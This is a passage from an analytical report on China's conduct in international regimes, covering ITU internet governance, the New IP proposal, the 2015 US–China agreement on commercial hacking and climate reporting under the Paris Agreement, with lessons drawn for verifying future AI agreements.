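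Even so, the conference split. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did, including China, Russia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and most African states. The other 55, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, India and nearly all of Europe, refused or held back. *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (Global Partners Digital, 2022) notes that less than half of the ITU's membership signed, and that those who stayed out objected to bringing the internet into the treaty at all. They seem to have worried more about the precedent than about the clauses, which would have changed little.

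The treaty has had almost no effect on how the internet works in either group of countries. China sided with the majority at the negotiations, but the companies and engineers who operated the network were mostly elsewhere and carried on as before. A UN majority has much less influence over a technology when the people who run it don't need the UN's permission.

### The World Internet Conference

The Chinese government then set up its own forum, the World Internet Conference, first held in November 2014 in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. Late on the last night, the organisers slipped a draft declaration under the doors of delegates' hotel rooms. It called for respect for internet sovereignty, and they asked delegates to endorse it by morning. Some objected, and the organisers dropped it. Xi gave his 2015 speech on sovereignty at the second conference. In 2017 the heads of Apple and Google attended,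 although people in China could not use Google's search engine.

In July 2022 the organisers turned the Wuzhen conference into a permanent international organisation based in Beijing. The government later took a similar step in AI, moving from an annual Shanghai conference to WAICO. The Wuzhen organisation publishes reports, awards prizes and gives Chinese officials a place to promote their vocabulary and a rival idea of who should govern the internet. It has no authority over internet names, addresses or protocols, and the Chinese government has not tried to give it any, so it does not so far amount to a rival system.

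### New IP: what the proposal would have changed

The boldest Chinese proposal came through the ITU's standardisation arm. In September 2019 Huawei, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented a paper there, "New IP, Shaping Future Network". According to ETNO, the association of European telecom operators, they wanted the ITU to lead the move to a new kind of network with a new protocol system and take responsibility for its "top-down design". The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, lists a state research institute, CAICT, among the backers instead of the ministry.

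Under the present Internet Protocol (IP), a computer splits data into packets and labels each with fixed-length source and destination addresses. Routers read the destination and pass the packet along as best they can, without guaranteeing when it will arrive. IP can run over fibre, Wi-Fi or satellite, and email, video and the web all run on top of it. Engineers call IP the "waist" of the internet because everything has to pass through it.

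Huawei wanted to redesign the Internet Protocol. Under its proposal, addresses could vary in length, so that a cheap sensor could use a short one, and they could identify a service or an object as well as a location. Senders could attach instructions telling routers how to handle each packet. The new protocol would guarantee delivery times, include built-in security, and connect many networks with different address formats. Proponents expected holographic calls, remote surgery and networked vehicles to need these features by 2030.

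### The engineers' objections and the reply

The most serious problem was that existing equipment could not read the new packets, so every border between the old network and the new would need a translator. In its formal reply to the ITU in March 2020, the IETF warned that such translation would probably add delay and make the system more fragile. The Internet Society feared that the internet would break into separate networks running different protocols.

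The critics also doubted that anyone needed a new protocol. The proponents had compared an imagined network of 2030 with the ordinary public internet, leaving out the private networks that hospitals, factories and banks can already buy. Their complaints about slow transfers applied to one older version of TCP, which runs on top of IP and which engineers can replace without changing IP. The IETF and the IEEE were already working on guaranteed delivery times. Many such features exist, but operators leave them switched off because they see no profit in them. One of the ITU's own study groups pointed out that some promised delays were physically impossible. Light travels only 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and less in glass fibre, so no protocol can provide a one-millisecond response across the world.

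European operators also objected that they might have to replace equipment before it had paid for itself. They wanted the IETF and the IEEE to keep developing protocols from the bottom up, and they noted that developing IP had never been part of the ITU's job.

Huawei replied that New IP was a research initiative concerned with how the network moves packets, and so had nothing to do with who governs the internet. The technical part of this reply has some merit, since ETNO itself accepted that augmented and virtual reality have requirements that current networks can hardly meet. Both main critics also had interests at stake. The Internet Society defends the multi-stakeholder model by profession, and the operators ETNO represents had invested in the old equipment. But if Huawei only wanted to test a new way of moving packets, it had no need to ask a UN agency for top-down design. It could have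 gone to the IETF or its research arm, where supporters held an informal side meeting in November 2019 but made no official proposal.

Outside engineering circles, the main worry about New IP was censorship. In March 2020 the *Financial Times* reported fears that the design would let a central part of the network cut off traffic to and from a chosen address. The Huawei papers were too general to confirm or rule this out, but a protocol that verified the identity behind each packet would certainly make users easier to trace. The Chinese government did not need New IP for control at home because it already filters the internet very effectively using today's protocol. The greater danger was abroad, where governments with less technical skill might have received tools for controlling the internet as part of the equipment they bought.

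In July 2020 Huawei renamed the proposal "Future Vertical Communication Networks" and said it was meant to connect specialised networks for particular industries. The Internet Society found the substance unchanged. The narrower stated aim answered one objection, because a protocol for factories need not split the public internet, but it also removed most of the reason for redesigning the internet's core. In December 2020 the two ITU study groups concerned declined to take up any New IP work and agreed to stop discussing it at least until the ITU's next standards assembly, in March 2022. They did so even though the ITU's secretary-general at the time, Zhao Houlin, was Chinese.

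Parts of the refused proposal came back under other names. The Internet Society lists 2021 proposals on "polymorphic networking" and on security for networks with guaranteed delivery times. Before the 2022 assembly, the Asia-Pacific regional group suggested that the ITU study numbering and addressing for networks beyond 5G. The Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2020 (WTSA-20)* (2022) warned that this had implications for internet addresses. The regional group also includes Japan and Australia, so not everything it proposes can be attributed to China. Still, the return of a refused idea in a milder form resembles what happened after WAPI.

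### China inside the system it criticises

China has meanwhile stayed in the system it wants governments to take over. A Chinese registry, CNNIC, runs the .cn domain within the global naming system, and in 2010 ICANN approved a second national domain written in Chinese characters. ICANN held a public meeting in Beijing in 2013. The government has not tried to replace the global directory of names with a separate Chinese one, although it has the engineers to do so.

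The one long interruption in the relationship lasted from 2001 to 2009, when the Chinese government stayed away from ICANN's committee of governments because Taiwan was present. It returned after a change in the name under which Taiwan took part. This is a clear case of linkage, but engineers from both sides kept working together. In 2006, during the boycott, specialists from CNNIC and Taiwan's registry published joint IETF guidelines for registering domain names in Chinese, where a word may have both a simplified and a traditional spelling. Neither government had to sign anything or recognise the other.

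Chinese participation in the IETF has also grown quietly. CNNIC engineers wrote part of the standard that allows email addresses in non-Latin scripts, and Huawei has for years been among the companies whose staff write the most IETF documents. From July 2020, supporters of New IP also brought some of its ideas to the IETF, including a draft on flexible-length addresses, and had to persuade other engineers on the merits. Since 2017 the government has pushed Chinese operators to adopt IPv6, the newer version of IP that the IETF designed, and Chinese networks have installed it rather than Huawei's New IP.

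China's filtering system interferes with the global internet. It blocks foreign sites partly by returning false answers when someone looks up their names. In March 2010 some of these false answers reached users in Chile and the United States, whose queries had gone to a copy of one of the internet's main directory servers in Beijing. The server's Swedish operator took the Beijing copy out of service. The leak was probably an accident, but it shows that censorship inside one country can unintentionally damage a shared system.

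Kastner and colleagues' bargaining theory explains this mixture fairly well. Chinese exporters, banks and technology companies need to reach the rest of the world, so leaving the global internet would be extremely expensive. The internet also works without the Chinese government's active support, so China can't win concessions by threatening to withhold it. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that China will accept the existing rules or free-ride on them, and in engineering it mostly has. Weiss and Wallace's theory better explains why Chinese diplomats keep contesting authority over the internet at the UN, where China gives up little by running a long campaign.

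### A cybercrime treaty and a twenty-year review

China had more success on cybercrime. The main international agreement was the Budapest Convention of 2001, which the Council of Europe had drafted with the United States and a few other countries. China never joined, objecting that it had played no part in writing it. In 2019 Russia, with China's support, won a vote in the UN General Assembly to begin negotiating a global treaty. The United States and the European Union opposed it, but it passed 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions.

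The Western governments took part in the negotiations anyway. Chinese delegates proposed making the spread of false information a crime, which would have written part of China's domestic censorship into international law. The final text does not include this offence. It covers acts such as hacking and online fraud, and it requires states to help each other collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, which human rights groups and many technology companies consider far too broad. It also has an article protecting state sovereignty, as many UN treaties do. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. China, the European Union and Britain signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The treaty deals with criminals and does not restrain hacking by governments.

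The Chinese government got the forum it preferred but lost the clause that worried its critics most. If Western governments had stayed away in protest, China and Russia could have written the text they wanted much more easily.

In December 2025 the General Assembly held its twenty-year review of the World Summit's results. China negotiated alongside the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries. In their joint submission, *The WSIS+20 Submission, G-77 & China Inputs* (2025), they asked for a central role for governments and the UN, a reaffirmation of each state's sovereign right to set its own digital policy, and definite arrangements for "enhanced cooperation". They also wanted to make the Internet Governance Forum permanent, as did Western governments and internet organisations.

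The talks nearly failed several times, according to the internet governance scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter in *Developments in the internet governance environment in Dezember 2025*, a digest from the German domain registry DENIC. On 17 December the Assembly adopted the result without a vote, making the forum permanent. A draft from four days earlier, published by the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA, 2025), stated that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It still mentioned enhanced cooperation, without defining it. Iraq complained on the bloc's behalf that the text had weak language on economic sanctions and left out the principle that richer states carry greater responsibilities, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), a record of the closing debate.

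China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded more content. *China calls for inclusive digital future at UN information society review* (Zhang, 2025), published in the state-owned *China Daily*, reports that he offered cooperation on 5G, computing infrastructure and satellite internet, and support for developing countries. The United States, whose position was further from the consensus than China's, raised the sharpest objections. Its delegate expressed "serious reservations" about any standard that would legitimise international governance of the internet, and opposed the text's references to the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

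Consensus was easier because the text allowed different readings. *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (Rosas, 2025), a commentary by an Internet Society director, describes the outcome as a significant victory for the multi-stakeholder model. The RCC, a telecoms body of post-Soviet states, read the same document as support for consolidating a multilateral approach. The wording better supports the Internet Society's reading, but the RCC's will be useful to governments that want to reopen the question.

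### Doha, November 2026

They had an opportunity at the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, a four-yearly meeting held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Some governments wanted to renegotiate the telecoms treaty that had split the membership in 2012, and others wanted to end the long review of it. Other proposals concerned the ITU's role in internet addresses, domain name security, and how networks pay each other for traffic. Beforehand, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned that new treaty talks would revive the 2012 split.

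Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed its final documents, according to *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, a report on the internet industry site CircleID. CRI, the Chinese state broadcaster, announced in *La Cina rieletta nel Consiglio dell'Unione internazionale delle telecomunicazioni* (2026) that China had won re-election to the ITU Council, which supervises the agency between conferences. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reports that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American who succeeded Zhao as secretary-general, ran unopposed and won a second term with 164 of the 173 votes cast.

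The outcome of the internet proposals is harder to establish. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how governments resolved them, and only authorised users can open the provisional documents. China signed the 2012 treaty and has long favoured a larger ITU role, so its general position is clear, but as of early December 2026 outsiders cannot yet see what its delegates accepted in Doha. This secrecy is one difference between the models, since the IETF debates on public mailing lists that anyone can read.

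The agreed priorities for the next four years also include secure and interoperable AI, support for international AI standards, and help for developing countries (Gibson 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). The ITU's first resolution on AI, in 2022, kept its work within its existing mandate, but Global Partners Digital predicted that some governments would later try to extend that mandate. Chinese companies already write most of the telecom contributions at the ITU. If governments bring AI safety standards there, Chinese proposals will meet less resistance than they would in ISO, and safety researchers without government or company backing will have less say.

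### The five questions

1. Did China join? Yes. It takes part in the ITU, ICANN's committee of governments, the Internet Governance Forum and, through its engineers, the IETF. It stayed out of the Budapest Convention but signed the UN cybercrime treaty.
2. Did it try to change the rules? Yes. It has tried since the World Summit to move authority from mixed bodies to governments, and New IP would have given the ITU control over the design of the internet's core protocol. It pursued these aims through official procedures and accepted the refusals, though similar ideas kept returning.
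3. Did it keep its promises? Partly. It has kept to the single global naming system, which is strongly in its own interest. It has also repeatedly joined UN texts that affirm the freedom to seek and receive information across borders, while running the world's largest system for preventing it.
4. Did it accept outside checking? Partly. Foreign engineers can measure Chinese routes, names and blocked sites from abroad without asking anyone's permission. They cannot see the orders that officials give to Chinese platforms, and nobody inspects the filtering system from inside.
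5. Did the arrangement survive political crises? Partly. The network and its naming system kept working through the Dubai split, the trade war and the war in Ukraine, and engineers on both sides of the Taiwan Strait went on cooperating. At government level, the dispute over Taiwan kept China out of ICANN's committee for about eight years.

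## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its companies. This is China's clearest promise on hacking by governments, which the UN cybercrime convention, agreed nine years later, does not cover. Keeping the promise would have meant giving up a benefit, because hackers in China's army had for years been taking designs and business plans from foreign firms.

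### What the two presidents promised

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same words in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), so the wording is not in dispute. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with attacks coming from their territory, have senior officials review those answers twice a year, and set up a hotline for disputes about them. The agreement includes no inspections or penalties, and it doesn't define what would count as proof of a violation.

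The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. In June 2015 the US government had disclosed a theft of its personnel files, which eventually proved to cover about 22 million people, and American officials privately blamed China. The promise would not have forbidden that theft, because the files were government secrets of little use to any company. It also did not forbid hacking into power grids, water systems or telephone networks. For those systems, the presidents only welcomed a July 2015 report in which UN experts asked states not to damage one another's critical infrastructure.

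The distinction between commercial and ordinary espionage came from the United States. In the White House's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama says that his government did not spy for commercial gain, so by his own account he gave up nothing. Many Chinese commentators thought the distinction self-serving. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, had leaked documents showing that its agencies also spied on foreign companies, including Huawei, although nobody has publicly shown that the agencies passed secrets to American competitors. By accepting the distinction, Xi conceded more than Obama did.

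By Obama's account, Xi said that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China, and Obama replied that he couldn't guarantee the actions of every American either. Xi's caveat was fair, but it also protected him by giving China a ready answer to any later accusation.

### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security firm, traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The Snowden leaks a few months later greatly weakened American complaints. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking, and China suspended a bilateral working group on cyber issues in response. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let his government freeze the property of foreign hackers.

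By early September the White House was reportedly deciding whether to sanction Chinese companies before Xi arrived (RANE, *U.S. China Diplomatic Solutions to Cybersecurity Problems*, 2015). Nine days before the announcement, Obama bluntly warned China in public (Newmyer, *Obama to China*, 2015). He held the sanctions back and Xi made the promise, which strongly suggests that the threat of sanctions led to it. This sequence does not show whether the threat also changed what Chinese hackers did.

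### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence comes from the security company FireEye. *Redline Drawn* (2016) uses FireEye's records from early 2013 to May 2016 to count network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, by 72 groups that its analysts believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. They found 262 compromises, 182 at American organisations and 80 at organisations in 25 other countries. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. The monthly figures seem to include every intrusion still under way, since 70 new ones in a single month would be more than a quarter of the total.

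Journalists drew different conclusions from the same FireEye report. A Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), cited security executives and government advisers who thought that China appeared to be keeping its word. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016) concluded that the agreement had made only a small difference, which is closer to FireEye's own view. FireEye's analysts dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. They saw a further dip just before Xi's visit, and thought he might have arranged the dip to avoid embarrassment.

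FireEye's count has several limits:

- FireEye sees mainly the networks of its customers and of victims who call it in. Hackers who know this can go elsewhere.
- Victims often discover an intruder months later, so the last few months look better than they were. This can't explain a decline that began two years before the count ended.
- An entry is not a theft. The count gives no idea of how much the hackers took or who received it.

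On the other hand, a company that sells protection against hackers has no commercial reason to announce that there are fewer of them.

Hacking continued after the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of them entered four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them. Another collected files on navigation software at an American technology company and apparently prepared to send them out. But FireEye did not confirm that business files left the network after the agreement in any of the ten cases it describes. It mostly saw intruders stealing passwords and installing back doors. The hackers may have had orders not to take business files, or FireEye may have missed the thefts.

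American officials were cautious too. In NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, one said the government was not ready to declare China in full compliance. But he thought the second round of talks had gone well, and noted that China had sent senior leaders even though the American homeland security secretary had pulled out.

### The accusations of 2018

In spring 2018 USTR claimed that China had broken the agreement, in a report that prepared the way for tariffs on Chinese goods. The State Department was more reserved, and in July it was still "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

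The formal accusation came on 20 December 2018, when the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. The department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With Ministry of State Security Charged* describes them as members of a group that security researchers call APT10. They allegedly worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. APT10 broke into managed service providers, which run computer systems and store data for other companies, and through them reached their clients. The alleged victims were in at least a dozen countries and in industries from banking to mining.

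Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the activity violated the 2015 commitment. The same day, two cabinet members wrote more cautiously in the State Department's *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* (2018) that the United States was "concerned" that it did. Britain's foreign secretary, quoted by SecurityWeek, accused China of breaking a similar promise to Britain and another made in the G20 group of large economies. The Australian government also blamed the Ministry of State Security in *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018).

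China denied all the charges, and Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying demanded that Washington withdraw them, according to China Daily's *China firmly opposes groundless accusations on cybersecurity issue* (2018). Her ministry also said that American network theft against foreign governments and companies had long been an "open secret", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *China accused by US and allies of 'massive hacking campaign'*. The Snowden documents partly support this, but American spying does not rebut the charge that China stole for its companies.

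The American case is unlikely to be tested in court, because the United States and China have no extradition treaty. Rosenstein's statistic that more than 90 per cent of his department's economic espionage cases involved China depends partly on where prosecutors chose to look. The administration also had an interest in making the accusation, because it was fighting a trade war with China. Britain and Australia had no trade war to justify, so their support for the accusation is the better reason to believe it.

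### Why the count fell

The decline began more than a year before the Xi–Obama promise, so the promise can't have started it. At most, it deepened the decline or kept the numbers low afterwards.

The threat of sanctions also came after the decline began. Obama's order dates from April 2015, and the reports of imminent sanctions from late that summer. The indictment of the five officers fits the timing much better, since it came in May 2014, just before the numbers began to fall. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, credited several causes together, including the threat of sanctions.

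Xi's reorganisation of the military could explain the decline almost as well. He took charge of a new leading group on internet security in February 2014, and his anti-corruption campaign went after officers who used state resources for their own ends. Some army hackers had probably been stealing for companies on the side, and Xi had his own reasons to stop them. The army did not combine its cyber units in a new Strategic Support Force until the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline. But the reforms began within three months of the indictment, so dates alone can't separate their effects.

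The men indicted in 2014 were army officers, while those indicted in 2018 allegedly belonged to APT10 and worked for civilian intelligence through a contractor. If American pressure had persuaded the Chinese state as a whole to stop, APT10 should have slowed down as well. But the State Department dates the group's intrusions into service providers to "at least 2014", so they continued through the years when FireEye reported a decline. This suggests a change inside the army rather than a national decision to give up commercial theft. A single group is weak evidence, though, and it doesn't show whether reform or fear of indictment caused the change.

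APT10's campaign against service providers also supports the suspicion that some hackers had merely become harder to detect. One break-in at a provider can open the networks of dozens of clients, so the number of break-ins can fall while the theft continues. PwC and BAE Systems exposed the campaign only in April 2017, after FireEye published its count. Still, FireEye found no sign that the groups had changed their methods together. One used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016, and another replaced its tools only after a report exposed them.

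The Chinese army probably reduced its commercial hacking, beginning in 2014 and mostly for reasons other than the 2015 promise, while some of the remaining theft became harder to detect. Measuring the two effects would require recounting the intrusions of 2014 to 2016 by start date, including all those discovered since.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Two later Chinese operations caused more alarm in Washington than APT10 did, but neither clearly broke the promise. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for hackers who entered American energy, water, transport and communications systems. American agencies believe they were preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis, for example over Taiwan. Another group, Salt Typhoon, broke into telephone companies and obtained call records. Volt Typhoon's work looks like preparation for war, and Salt Typhoon's is ordinary espionage on an exceptional scale.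 China denies both operations. Under the UN experts' report that Xi and Obama welcomed, states should not damage infrastructure. Volt Typhoon came closer to violating that report, but the hackers had apparently only gained access to the systems.

### The problem of attribution

To prove a breach of the 2015 promise, an accuser has to show three things, each harder than the last: that someone broke in, that the intruders worked for China's government or with its knowing support, and that they meant to help a company.

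Victims can usually establish that a break-in occurred. FireEye infers where the hackers work from clues such as the language settings in their code, their hours of activity and the servers they rent. Hackers can fake any one of these, so FireEye looks for many that point to the same place. Whether the government directed the hackers is less certain. FireEye doubts that the state directs all 72 groups to the same degree, since they include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. An analyst interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* described a robust Chinese market for hacking contractors.

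The purpose of a theft is the hardest thing to prove. Air forces and aircraft makers can both use navigation software, and the Japanese and South Korean conglomerates that Chinese hackers target also supply their countries' armed forces. Only someone who knows where the files went can tell espionage from commercial theft, and the evidence of where they went is in China. If American intelligence has that evidence, publishing it could expose the source. The accuser therefore usually makes a general claim, which the accused can deny without consequence.

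### The five questions

1. Did China join? Yes. Xi announced the promise in person, and China made similar ones to Britain and the G20 within months.
2. Did it try to change the rules? No. It accepted an American distinction that its own press had mocked.
3. Did it keep its promises? Partly. It took part in the talks, and observers saw fewer break-ins. If the APT10 charges are true, however, it never fully kept the central commitment, and the answer is no.
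4. Did it accept outside checking? No. Victims can examine their own networks, but on who ordered a theft and who benefited, foreigners have only the government's word.
5. Did the arrangement survive political crises? No. The talks outlasted the change of American president and met in October 2017, then lapsed as the trade war began. Neither government has formally renounced the promise.

A promise that depends on motive would be especially weak for AI. The weights of a frontier model, the numbers that training produces, are valuable to armies, intelligence services and companies, so a government that stole them could call the theft ordinary espionage. When Americans accuse Chinese firms of copying American models, it is similarly hard to establish who directed the work. If countries instead banned entering certain systems for any purpose, such as the networks of named AI laboratories or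 the controls of power stations, the accuser would not have to prove motive, which is the last and hardest step. But such a ban would also forbid operations that both countries' intelligence services now regard as their job, which is presumably why the presidents chose the narrower promise in 2015.

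## Climate negotiations: from Copenhagen to the Paris Agreement and after

Outsiders can estimate a country's greenhouse gas emissions far more easily than they can establish why someone stole a file. Most human-caused carbon dioxide (CO2) comes from burning coal, oil and gas, and mines, customs offices and power companies record how much of each they handle. The climate regime could therefore ask governments for figures that others could check, which the 2015 hacking agreement did not attempt. China ratified the regime's founding treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in January 1993. For most of the next two decades, its negotiators tried to keep developing countries, including China, free of binding duties and foreign review.

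### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Under the 1992 convention, all states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the climate. Industrialised countries are supposed to cut emissions first, because they put most of the CO2 in the atmosphere, where it stays for centuries, and can better afford to act. An annex to the convention lists these countries, and the richest of them also have to help pay for developing countries' efforts. The 1987 ozone treaty also treated developing countries differently, but they took on the same controls after a delay. The climate convention set no date for them to follow, and the binding limits in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol applied only to countries in the annex.

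China was poor when diplomats drew up the list. By about 2006 it had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter, but the list had hardly changed. Chinese officials argued that China still emitted much less per person than the United States and had added far less of the greenhouse gas already in the atmosphere. Both points were true, but the argument has weakened because the average person in China now emits more than the average person in the European Union.

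American policy was just as self-interested. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind the United States without also binding developing countries, and in 2001 George W. Bush abandoned Kyoto. Each government could cite the other as its reason for holding back.

### Measuring, reporting and verifying

Negotiators use the abbreviation MRV for measuring, reporting and verifying emissions. To measure CO2, statisticians multiply the tonnes of each fuel burned by its energy content and by the CO2 released per unit of energy. They then add emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making, which releases CO2 from limestone as well as from fuel. Governments report their totals and methods to the UN. Experts from other countries verify these reports by checking the calculations, asking questions and publishing their findings, but they do not make unannounced visits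 to power stations.

China's main targets are harder to check, because they concern carbon intensity, the CO2 emitted per unit of economic output. If an economy grows by 5 per cent a year for five years and its carbon intensity falls by 18 per cent over that period, its emissions still rise by nearly 5 per cent. Anyone who checks such a target also has to trust the government's growth figures.

### Copenhagen, 2009

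Less than two weeks before the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, the Chinese government promised to cut carbon intensity by 40–45 per cent from its 2005 level by 2020. It presented the target as a developing country's voluntary action, which China would check itself.

The United States wanted other countries to be able to check China's progress too. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, offered to help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries if all major economies accepted transparency. Chinese negotiators objected that China had chosen its target freely and was paying for it alone, so foreign review would infringe its sovereignty. On the last day, Premier Wen Jiabao stayed away from a meeting of leaders and sent a vice foreign minister in his place. Mark Lynas, a British writer who was in the room with the Maldives delegation, reported that the Chinese side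 insisted on deleting the rich countries' own goal of an 80 per cent cut by 2050.

Obama eventually walked in on a meeting between Wen and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, and they settled the wording. Developing countries would check their own actions and report on them every two years. The reports would go through "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. A few governments, including those of Venezuela and Sudan, objected to the accord, so the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it.

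Lynas's account shaped the Western view of Copenhagen, but it leaves out the weakness of the American offer. Obama had proposed a 17 per cent cut from 2005 levels, which was only about 4 per cent from 1990 levels, and the Senate never passed the law needed to deliver it. India also disliked foreign review. Even so, China had no obvious reason to strike out a target that bound only other countries, unless its officials expected a global goal to bind China too one day.

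China submitted its first report under the new procedure in January 2017, two years late.

### The 2014 announcement and the Paris rules

In November 2014 Obama and Xi jointly announced in Beijing their targets for the next climate treaty. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025. China intended its CO2 emissions to peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and to get about 20 per cent of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels. It had never before promised that its total emissions would stop growing. The two presidents also added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances" to the old principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, so that a country's duties could change as it grew richer. Negotiators copied the phrase into the Paris Agreement the next year.

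Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target. It must submit a new one every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to achieve the target. In its first contribution, submitted in June 2015, China pledged to cut carbon intensity by 60–65 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030.

The reporting duty is binding and applies to every country in the agreement. Governments agreed the details at Katowice, Poland, in 2018. American negotiators pressed for common rules there even though President Trump had already announced that the United States would leave the agreement. Each country must submit a transparency report every two years, starting at the end of 2024. A team of foreign experts reviews the report, and other governments may ask questions about it.

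Developing countries have some leeway. A government that considers its capacity too limited can report emissions data that are three years old instead of two, and can have the experts review its report from an office abroad instead of visiting. It decides for itself whether it needs this flexibility, and the reviewers may not challenge the decision. Reviews must also be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". When China sent its first transparency report in 2024, its latest inventory covered 2021. China had earlier insisted on checking itself, but it now accepted review by foreigners, on terms that demanded little of it.

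### Why China moved

Air pollution is the explanation that best fits the timing. In January 2013 smog covered Beijing for weeks, and people who had ignored climate policy could now see and smell what coal did. In September the government ordered the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou to limit coal use. In Weiss and Wallace's terms, coal had become a more central issue because it now affected public safety. But air pollution can't explain everything, because filters on power stations remove soot and sulphur without removing CO2, and smog gave the government no reason to accept foreign review.

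China's clean-energy industry probably influenced its climate policy less in 2014 than it does now. Chinese firms already made most of the world's solar panels, which gave the government an interest in other countries' climate targets. That interest grew as Chinese firms also came to dominate the markets for batteries and electric cars, and it best explains why China stayed in the regime after the United States left.

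American diplomacy influenced the form and timing of the 2014 announcement. Officials had negotiated it in secret for months, and the announcement gave Xi equal standing with the American president. But China kept its pledges after Trump first withdrew from the Paris Agreement, so it did not need American encouragement to continue.

The design of the Paris Agreement best explains why China accepted outside review. Each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, so reviewers can embarrass a government but can't impose anything on it. The United States also wanted this design, because a treaty with binding targets would have needed the Senate's approval.

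Kastner and colleagues' bargaining theory explains the change reasonably well. At Copenhagen, no deal could work without China, and China could accept having no deal, so it withheld agreement to get better terms. By 2014, coal pollution was harming people in its own cities, which made inaction worse for China, and the terms on offer had improved. Both changes were probably necessary. If the treaty had imposed binding targets, I expect China would still have built cleaner power stations to reduce smog, but would have refused to agree, as it had at Copenhagen.

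### Promises and results

The 2025 results below come from the environment ministry's annual report, as summarised in Xinhua's *China makes significant progress in climate action, charts green path* (2026). Xinhua's *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030* (2026) lists two of the targets for the end of the decade.

| Promise | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005 | 2020 | 48.4%, by China's figures: met |
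| Non-fossil energy about 15% of consumption | 2020 | 15.9%: met |
| Carbon intensity 18% below 2020 | 2025 | 17.7% on a revised measure, 12.4% on the old one: missed |
| Non-fossil energy about 20% | 2025 | 21.7%: met |
| 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power | 2030 | 1,840 gigawatts at the end of 2025: met early |
| Carbon intensity 17% below 2025 | 2030 | Open |
| Carbon intensity more than 65% below 2005 | 2030 | Open, and dependent on the measure |
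| Non-fossil energy 25% | 2030 | Open |
| Peak in CO2 emissions | Before 2030 | Possibly reached already |
| Net greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak | 2035 | Open |

The Chinese government usually promises roughly what its planners already expect to deliver, and often exceeds its targets. This makes its record look better than that of a government with harder targets, but it also makes its promises a better guide to what it will do. The exception is the 18 per cent target for 2025, which it missed because growth after the pandemic relied heavily on energy-intensive industry.

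Xi announced the 2035 target in September 2025, and it is China's first to cover all greenhouse gases and the whole economy. Many analysts had called for a cut nearer 30 per cent. Xi did not give the level or date of the peak, and a higher peak would make the target easier to meet. The International Energy Agency expects China's energy-related CO2 to fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035 under its stated policies, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). That would be a fall of about 15 per cent, so China may well beat this target too.

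### Two revisions of the data

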